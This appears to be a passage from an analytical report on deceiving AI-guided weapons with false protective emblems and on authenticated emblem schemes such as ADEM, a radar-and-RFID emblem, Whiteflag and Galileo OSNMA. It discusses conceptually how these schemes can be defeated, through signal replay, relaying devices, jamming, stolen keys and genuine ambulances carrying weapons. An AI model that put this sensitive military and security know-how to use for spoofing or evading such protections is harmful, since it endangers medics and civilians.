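No public report seems to document anyone faking a protected emblem or signal to deceive a machine. The sunglasses Kwik described for the Lieber Institute in 2024 were hypothetical, as was the convoy in the institute's June 2026 article. Specialists arguing that the law already covers such deception would have had good reason to cite a real case if they had known of one.

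Such cases may be rare because the emblem currently gives little protection in the war where AI-guided drones are most common. A Ukrainian paramedic told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that medical vehicles had become a priority target for Russian drone operators. Ukraine's health ministry counts at least 443 emergency vehicles destroyed or damaged. The count does not record how many attackers saw a red cross, but crews who believe that the cross attracts fire have no reason to fake one. A false emblem also has no effect on enemy software that was never trained to recognise emblems.

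Deceptions of AI systems may also happen without being noticed. The bib in Colombia became known through leaked photographs, the Jenin raid through video from inside the hospital, and the US aircraft through officials who talked to reporters. When a machine holds fire because of a false medical signal, the vehicle drives on, there is no wreckage and there are no witnesses. The defenders may never learn that the signal was false. If the vehicle later attacks them, they may blame a gap in radar coverage or a slow crew.

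Any record of such a deception would be in the system's logs, which armies keep secret. An army that discovers the deception also has a reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would tell other enemies that the method works. Suppose 100 such deceptions had succeeded, and that each had a 10% chance that its log survived, a 10% chance that somebody then examined the log and recognised the fraud, and a 10% chance that the finding then became public. Each deception would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming publicly known, and there would be about a 90% chance that none had.

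It is also hard to document that a painted red cross deceived a drone's software, because the emblem can deceive the operator at the same time. Witnesses would report ordinary misuse of the emblem, and nobody outside the drone's unit could tell whether it had deceived the software, the operator or both. To document a case involving the software, investigators would need a log in which the software labelled the object as protected, proof that the object was not entitled to the emblem, and a record that the label stopped an attack. Captured files showing that the deceiver had tested the emblem on similar software would also establish that it was meant for a machine.

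## Trials of signs and signals that can be authenticated

A detector cannot find a flaw in a well-copied red cross or transponder code. The alternative is to require proof of who issued the sign, which a digital signature can provide. The issuer signs a message with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed.

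A signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed. As a post for the ICRC (2021) pointed out, anyone can generate any number of keys and signatures, so an army could put valid signatures on its own false emblems. Somebody therefore has to vouch for the key, and an enemy has to be able to check this without revealing a planned attack.

### How the Authentic Digital Emblem works

The most developed system is the Authentic Digital EMblem (ADEM), which Felix Linker and David Basin designed at ETH Zurich after the ICRC asked for help in 2020. The ICRC chose ADEM from several proposals after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. ADEM marks digital services, such as a hospital's patient database or web server, rather than vehicles or buildings, and a drone's camera cannot detect it.

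A hospital first writes the emblem, a short signed file. Under the *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), the file lists the domain names or internet addresses it covers, its issue and expiry times and, preferably, the issuer's name. The specification's example is valid for 31 days. The hospital may cover only services used solely for protected purposes, so a server that also handles a barracks' email does not qualify.

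An authority, such as a state or an aid organisation, then signs a second file, called an endorsement, which confirms that a public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses or cap the lifetime of each emblem. The hospital must also tie its main key to its web domain through a certificate that appears in public logs. This prevents it from showing different keys to different people or later denying that it used one.

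The emblem must also reach a possible attacker without alerting the hospital. If the hospital could see every check, the emblem would double as an intrusion alarm, and no armed force would look for it. This rules out the usual way of proving identity online, in which one computer sends a fresh challenge and the other answers. An ADEM emblem is instead a fixed file that an attacker can verify later on his own machine. He can look it up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, where his query is one of many. A server can also send the file unasked to every visitor, so receiving it does not show that a visitor was checking for it.

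The attacker's software then checks the signatures, the expiry dates and the limits that the endorsements set. This check has five possible results, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What the check establishes |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Nothing about who issued the emblem |
| Invalid | A signature, date or limit is wrong |
| Signed | The holder of a certain key issued it |
| Organisational | The owner of a named web domain issued it |
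| Endorsed | Another organisation vouches for that owner |

Each of the last three has an "untrusted" version and a "trusted" one, for cases where the attacker's side already trusts a relevant key. The difference matters even at the top level, because a deceiver could register two web domains and have one endorse the other, which would produce an "endorsed, untrusted" result. The software therefore also reports which organisations gave the endorsements, and people have to decide in advance which to believe. The specification gives no definite rule for that choice.

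One check does not cover a whole network. *An Authenticated Digital EMblem* (Linker, Jackson and Basin, 2023), an older version of the specification, warns that malware that infects a router must check again whether the machines it can now reach are protected.

Withdrawing an emblem is harder than issuing one. Each emblem expires automatically, but someone who steals the hospital's signing key can issue new ones until the endorsement of that key also expires. Linker leaves the attacker's software to check whether a certificate is still valid, and recommends the revocation lists that browser makers distribute for offline use. Checking an offline list doesn't reveal who is checking, but the list may be days old.

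Secret checks also limit what a hospital can prove after an attack. In *Digital Emblems*, Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) distinguish proof that an emblem was available from proof that the attacker obtained or verified it. They note that if checks are undetectable, neither obtaining nor verifying can be proved. A hospital could therefore show that it displayed its emblem, but only the attacker's own records would show that he had read it.

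### Trials so far

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn included ADEM in Crossed Swords 2025, an exercise with 240 participants that ran from 27 October to 7 November. Some participants practised offensive operations, and in a war such units would have to look for the emblem. The slides *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) mention ADEM in one line and give no results. A useful report would include how many marked services the attackers' tools recognised, how many the attackers then spared, and whether the defenders noticed the checks.

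Linker has also analysed the design's security under a broad set of assumed attacks. ETH Board's *Digital emblem for humanitarian law in cyberspace* reports that he concluded attackers cannot misuse the emblem. That conclusion depends on who counts as an attacker, and later work by other researchers, including Basin, treated the people who run the protected network as attackers.

Standards for digital emblems are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on them since July 2025. According to the IETF announcement, the group is to produce three documents in strict order: requirements, an architecture, and a protocol for finding and validating emblems through DNS. The group planned to issue a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026. Rosenberg's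 (2026) paper on the architecture, in *Digital Emblems*, does not yet propose a specific one.

The requirements draft allows for physical objects in principle. Its use cases include diplomatic pouches, shipments of hazardous waste, and civil flights whose emblems would carry a tail number, flight plan and current location. But for the red cross and the other emblems of the laws of war, it covers only digital services. Extending this coverage to a medical aircraft would need a further standard.

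On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva and began the project's second phase. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies had already tried the prototype, but refining it will take several more years and nobody yet knows what it will cost. Microsoft supports the project, so it has no reason to exaggerate the remaining work. Its *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* lists deploying, discovering, authenticating and verifying the emblem, which is nearly the whole procedure, as steps that still need testing in real conditions.

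States also have to change the law, either by amending Annex I of Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Until they do, forging an ADEM emblem may not breach Article 38, because that article protects signs that the treaties provide for, and the ADEM emblem is not yet one of them.

It is also unknown whether armed forces will check for the emblem at all. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people may have feared in 1864 that a red cross would draw fire on military ambulances, but that the opposite happened. Paramedics in Ukraine say that it does draw fire. To allow for this risk, issuers under the requirements draft must be able to remove an emblem, without leaving evidence that it was ever there, whenever the risk seems greater than the benefit.

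### An emblem for radar, radio and infrared

Hinck and colleagues want to authenticate the protection of physical places as well. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial. It combines a signal that carries a long way with a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a chip that answers a radio request from nearby. A missile approaching a hospital would go through this sequence:

1. The missile receives a radar signal that the hospital transmits all the time, with its position and a secure code.
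2. The missile works out its own position by satellite navigation.
3. It queries a database to confirm that a protected facility exists at that place and that the code is authentic.
4. It sends a request to the hospital's RFID tag.
5. If the tag answers, the missile breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

Hinck and colleagues expect the radar signal to give up to 30 seconds' notice. At 250 metres a second, a missile covers 7.5 kilometres in that time, which may be enough to query a database and turn away. The tag leaves much less time. If the missile can read it from 500 metres, it has two seconds to send the request, receive the answer and steer clear of the building. The sequence also relies on satellite navigation, so spoofing the receiver could make the missile look up the wrong place.

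The proof of authenticity has to fit into the signal. A standard digital certificate takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, but a passive tag, which has no battery, holds only about 1 kilobyte. Hinck and colleagues conclude that the certificate may need to be smaller. This looks feasible, because much of a certificate consists of names and formatting. A smaller certificate could contain an identity number, a position and an expiry date (say 30 bytes together), a public key (32 bytes) and two compact modern signatures (64 bytes each), for a total of 190 bytes.

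For infrared and ordinary cameras, the proposal relies on software that recognises painted emblems, medics at work, and people who are wounded or surrendering. It also includes laying out field hospitals in the shape of a cross, so that a missile that navigates by measuring ground height could recognise them. These measures do not prevent forgery, because nobody can authenticate a shape or a posture.

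Ambulances are a problem because they move, and the database lists fixed positions. The paper suggests giving them short-range tags. It also considers tagging all weapons instead, so that a weapon system would spare anyone without a tag. Civilians would then need no equipment to be protected, but deception would be very easy, since a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag from his rifle.

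Hinck and colleagues raise several objections themselves. An enemy could jam the hospital's radar signal, which would stop attacking weapons from recognising the hospital. Governments and manufacturers could refuse to fit the equipment or program weapons to ignore it. Misuse would also bring a greater reward than painting a false cross does, because a successful forgery would call off an attack automatically. Having a person review doubtful cases would not remove that reward, since even a pause gives the defender time to shoot down the weapon.

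They recommend a central authority, such as the ICRC, that could revoke misused emblems or even all of an offending party's emblems. Revoking them all would also take the sign away from that party's honest medics, who would still be entitled to protection. The ICRC does not want the role. D'Cunha and Vignati write that no international body will control or authorise individual uses of the digital emblem, just as none decides when a medic may display a red cross.

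### Whiteflag

The Whiteflag protocol, a third approach, lets organisations post standard messages about protected sites, emergencies and other events on a blockchain, a shared record that is copied across many computers and very hard to alter. Devitt and colleagues, who include one of the protocol's developers, explain that readers can verify who sent each message and that senders can encrypt messages so only chosen parties can read them.

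Anyone who keeps a copy of a blockchain can read it without revealing that they are reading it. But the record is permanent, which is a problem for a clinic that later wants to hide where it was, unless it encrypted the message. Messages about moving objects also go out of date. A convoy travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres from its reported position after ten minutes.

| | ADEM | Cross-frequency emblem | Whiteflag |
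|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Digital services | Mainly hospitals and other fixed sites | Sites, people and events |
| Where an attacker looks | DNS or network traffic | Radar signal, database and radio tag | A blockchain |
| Who vouches for the bearer | Authorities that the attacker chooses to trust | A central body | Sources that the reader chooses to trust |
| Can the bearer notice a check? | Not if it works as designed | Yes, because the weapon contacts the tag | No, if the reader has a copy |
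| Stage | Prototype | Proposal | Software tried on a test network |

Devitt and colleagues place Whiteflag at level 5 of 9 on a common scale of technical maturity. The protocol works and testers found it useful, but its developers still had to test it in realistic operations and connect it to military systems. A blockchain also preserves false reports along with true ones, because it can show who claimed that a building was a hospital but can't show whether the claim was true.

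### Galileo's signed messages

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, offers a free authentication service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It became operational in July 2025 after several years of public testing. Receivers need suitable software to use it.

The satellites transmit data slowly and cannot exchange messages with each receiver, so they do not put a full digital signature on every message. Each message comes with a short code, computed from the message and a key that is still secret. About 30 seconds later the satellite broadcasts the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the result with the code it received earlier. To forge a matching code, someone would have needed the key before its release. A forger cannot invent keys either, because a fixed calculation on each new key produces the earlier ones and finally one with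 a full digital signature.

The receiver has to know the approximate time. If its clock is several minutes slow, a forger can compute valid codes with keys that are already public.

OSNMA protects the message's content, including the satellite's orbit and the time, but not when each signal arrives, so it does not stop replay. A forger can separate the recorded signals by satellite and delay each one by a different amount to shift the calculated position, and every code still passes. The clock check does not catch this because it tolerates errors of many seconds, and the forger needs delays of only millionths of a second.

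A signed medical transponder code would have the same weakness. A drone could record the code from a real medical helicopter and repeat it. Adding the time and position to the signed message would make copies much easier to detect. If each message were valid for five seconds and the helicopter flew at 70 metres a second, an air defence unit could reject any copy sent from more than about 350 metres from the stated position. The unit would need radar or some other independent way to locate the transmitter.

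### A copied emblem and a relaying device

An ADEM emblem is also easy to copy, but it names the addresses it covers, so a copy on another server protects nothing. A cyber agent that taught itself to pose as the ICRC would fail for this reason. Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* that the people who run the network can more simply give a protected hospital's address to a military computer, so that an attacker who checks the address finds a valid emblem.

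A secure chip in the hospital's computer could prevent this by proving, for each connection, that it holds a key that cannot leave the chip. But the administrator could then route the military computer's traffic through the hospital's computer, so the attacker would see a genuine proof from a protected device while actually communicating with the military one. Stronger signatures do not help, because the administrator controls which machine an address or key leads to.

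Liskij and colleagues therefore have the attacker check from inside the device. He first plants a small program on the computer he is investigating, which opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server he controls. On a protected device, a secure part of the processor adds a token to every outgoing encrypted connection. The token contains a signature and a digest of the memory of the program that opened the connection. The attacker later compares this digest with the one his program should have produced. If they match, his program and the secure processor are on the same machine.

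The server disguises its part of the check as a normal connection, so neither the administrator nor the secure processor can detect it. The method also conceals the contents of memory, since the attacker can only test whether his guess is right. In the researchers' prototype, producing a token delayed each connection by about 144 milliseconds.

The scheme depends on the planted program staying hidden, because an administrator who finds it can run it on the military computer and produce a misleading result. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted keys from secure processors of this type, and anyone who does so can clone the emblem. A missing or invalid token does not prove that a device is unprotected, since somebody may have interfered with it.

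There is also a legal difficulty, because the attacker has to break into a hospital's computer to learn that it is protected. D'Cunha and Vignati stress that the duty to respect medical services forbids interfering with their work as well as attacking them. A tiny program that opens one connection might not interfere with anything, but a hospital that discovers it cannot tell what it was for and may have to shut down the machine.

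The same trick could be used with vehicles. A radio on an ammunition truck could pass on a drone's challenge to a real ambulance elsewhere and return the answer. If the ambulance's tag answers quickly and predictably, the drone could detect this by timing the reply, since a detour to an ambulance 3 kilometres from the truck adds at least 20 microseconds. Liskij and colleagues reject such timing for computers partly because an attacker on the internet is not close to the device. A drone is close, but sending a challenge reveals its presence, and timing does not help if the ambulance is parked beside the truck.

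### A dishonest issuer and a loaded ambulance

Authentication moves trust from the sign to whoever vouches for it, which is a serious problem in a war between states. Each state authorises its own military medical services, so the emblem of an enemy field hospital will often have no endorsement except the enemy's. Linker suggests that armed forces could rely on the keys of their own state or its allies, but those states are unlikely to endorse the other side's hospitals. A neutral state or aid organisation could add a second endorsement if it could inspect the site.

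An emblem that only the enemy has endorsed still has some value, because it records who made the claim. In the repeated game described earlier, a deception was worthwhile only if its gain exceeded nine months of losses multiplied by the chance that the victim detected and correctly attributed it. If the victim discovers half of all false emblems but can attribute only 40% of those, this threshold is 1.8 months of losses. If signatures make attribution certain, the threshold rises to 4.5 months, but signatures don't help the victim discover the other half.

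A genuine ambulance that carries weapons passes every test. Its key is valid, the body that authorised it is honest, it is in the right place, and no other device is relaying for it. Authentication establishes who the bearer is and who authorised it, but not what is inside. A hospital server that secretly runs a military program presents the same problem.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles show a medical sign and 100 of them are deceptive. Of those 100, 90 use a forged sign and 10 are real ambulances carrying ammunition. Perfect authentication removes the 90 forgeries, so only 10 of the remaining 910 vehicles, or 1.1%, are deceptive. If the deceivers respond by loading ammunition into 45 more real ambulances, the share rises to 6%. Defenders who rely on authentication may have stopped inspecting vehicles by then.

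### No emblem, or no connection

Under Additional Protocol I, an unmarked hospital keeps its protection. Software that spared only authenticated hospitals would make protection depend on authentication, and would most harm clinics that cannot afford the technology. Stéphane Duguin, the head of a Geneva foundation that helps humanitarian organisations with cybersecurity, told Swissinfo that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt the digital emblem. Improvised aid posts, wounded soldiers and most civilians would have no authenticated sign.

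A hospital that loses power shortly before its 31-day emblem expires might be unable to issue a new one, leaving it without a valid emblem. ADEM allows emblems with only a simple signature in emergencies, but strongly advises against accepting them unless the attacker has confirmed the key in some other way. The attacker may also be offline, in which case a program that has stored the necessary keys can still verify an emblem it receives but cannot look up a new one in DNS. Fainchtein and colleagues require that the general architecture for digital emblems not depend on internet access, though individual standards may.

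For the cross-frequency emblem, Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person when the missile cannot reach the database, but whatever cut off the database may also have cut off the link to that person. The designers therefore have to decide what the missile does by default when it can reach neither. Anyone who jams the signal can then cause a strike on a hospital if the default is to attack, or protect an ammunition depot if the default is to abort.

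As more medical units get an authenticated emblem, not having one becomes stronger evidence that a unit is not medical. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trucks are medical and 60% of those have a working authenticated emblem. Of the 970 trucks without one, 20 are medical, or about 2%, compared with 5% of all trucks. If 99% of medical trucks have a working emblem, only about one in 1,900 trucks without one is medical. Software that estimates status from such figures would then treat a missing emblem as strong evidence that a truck is military, so the last few medics without one would be in more danger than when hardly any medics had one.
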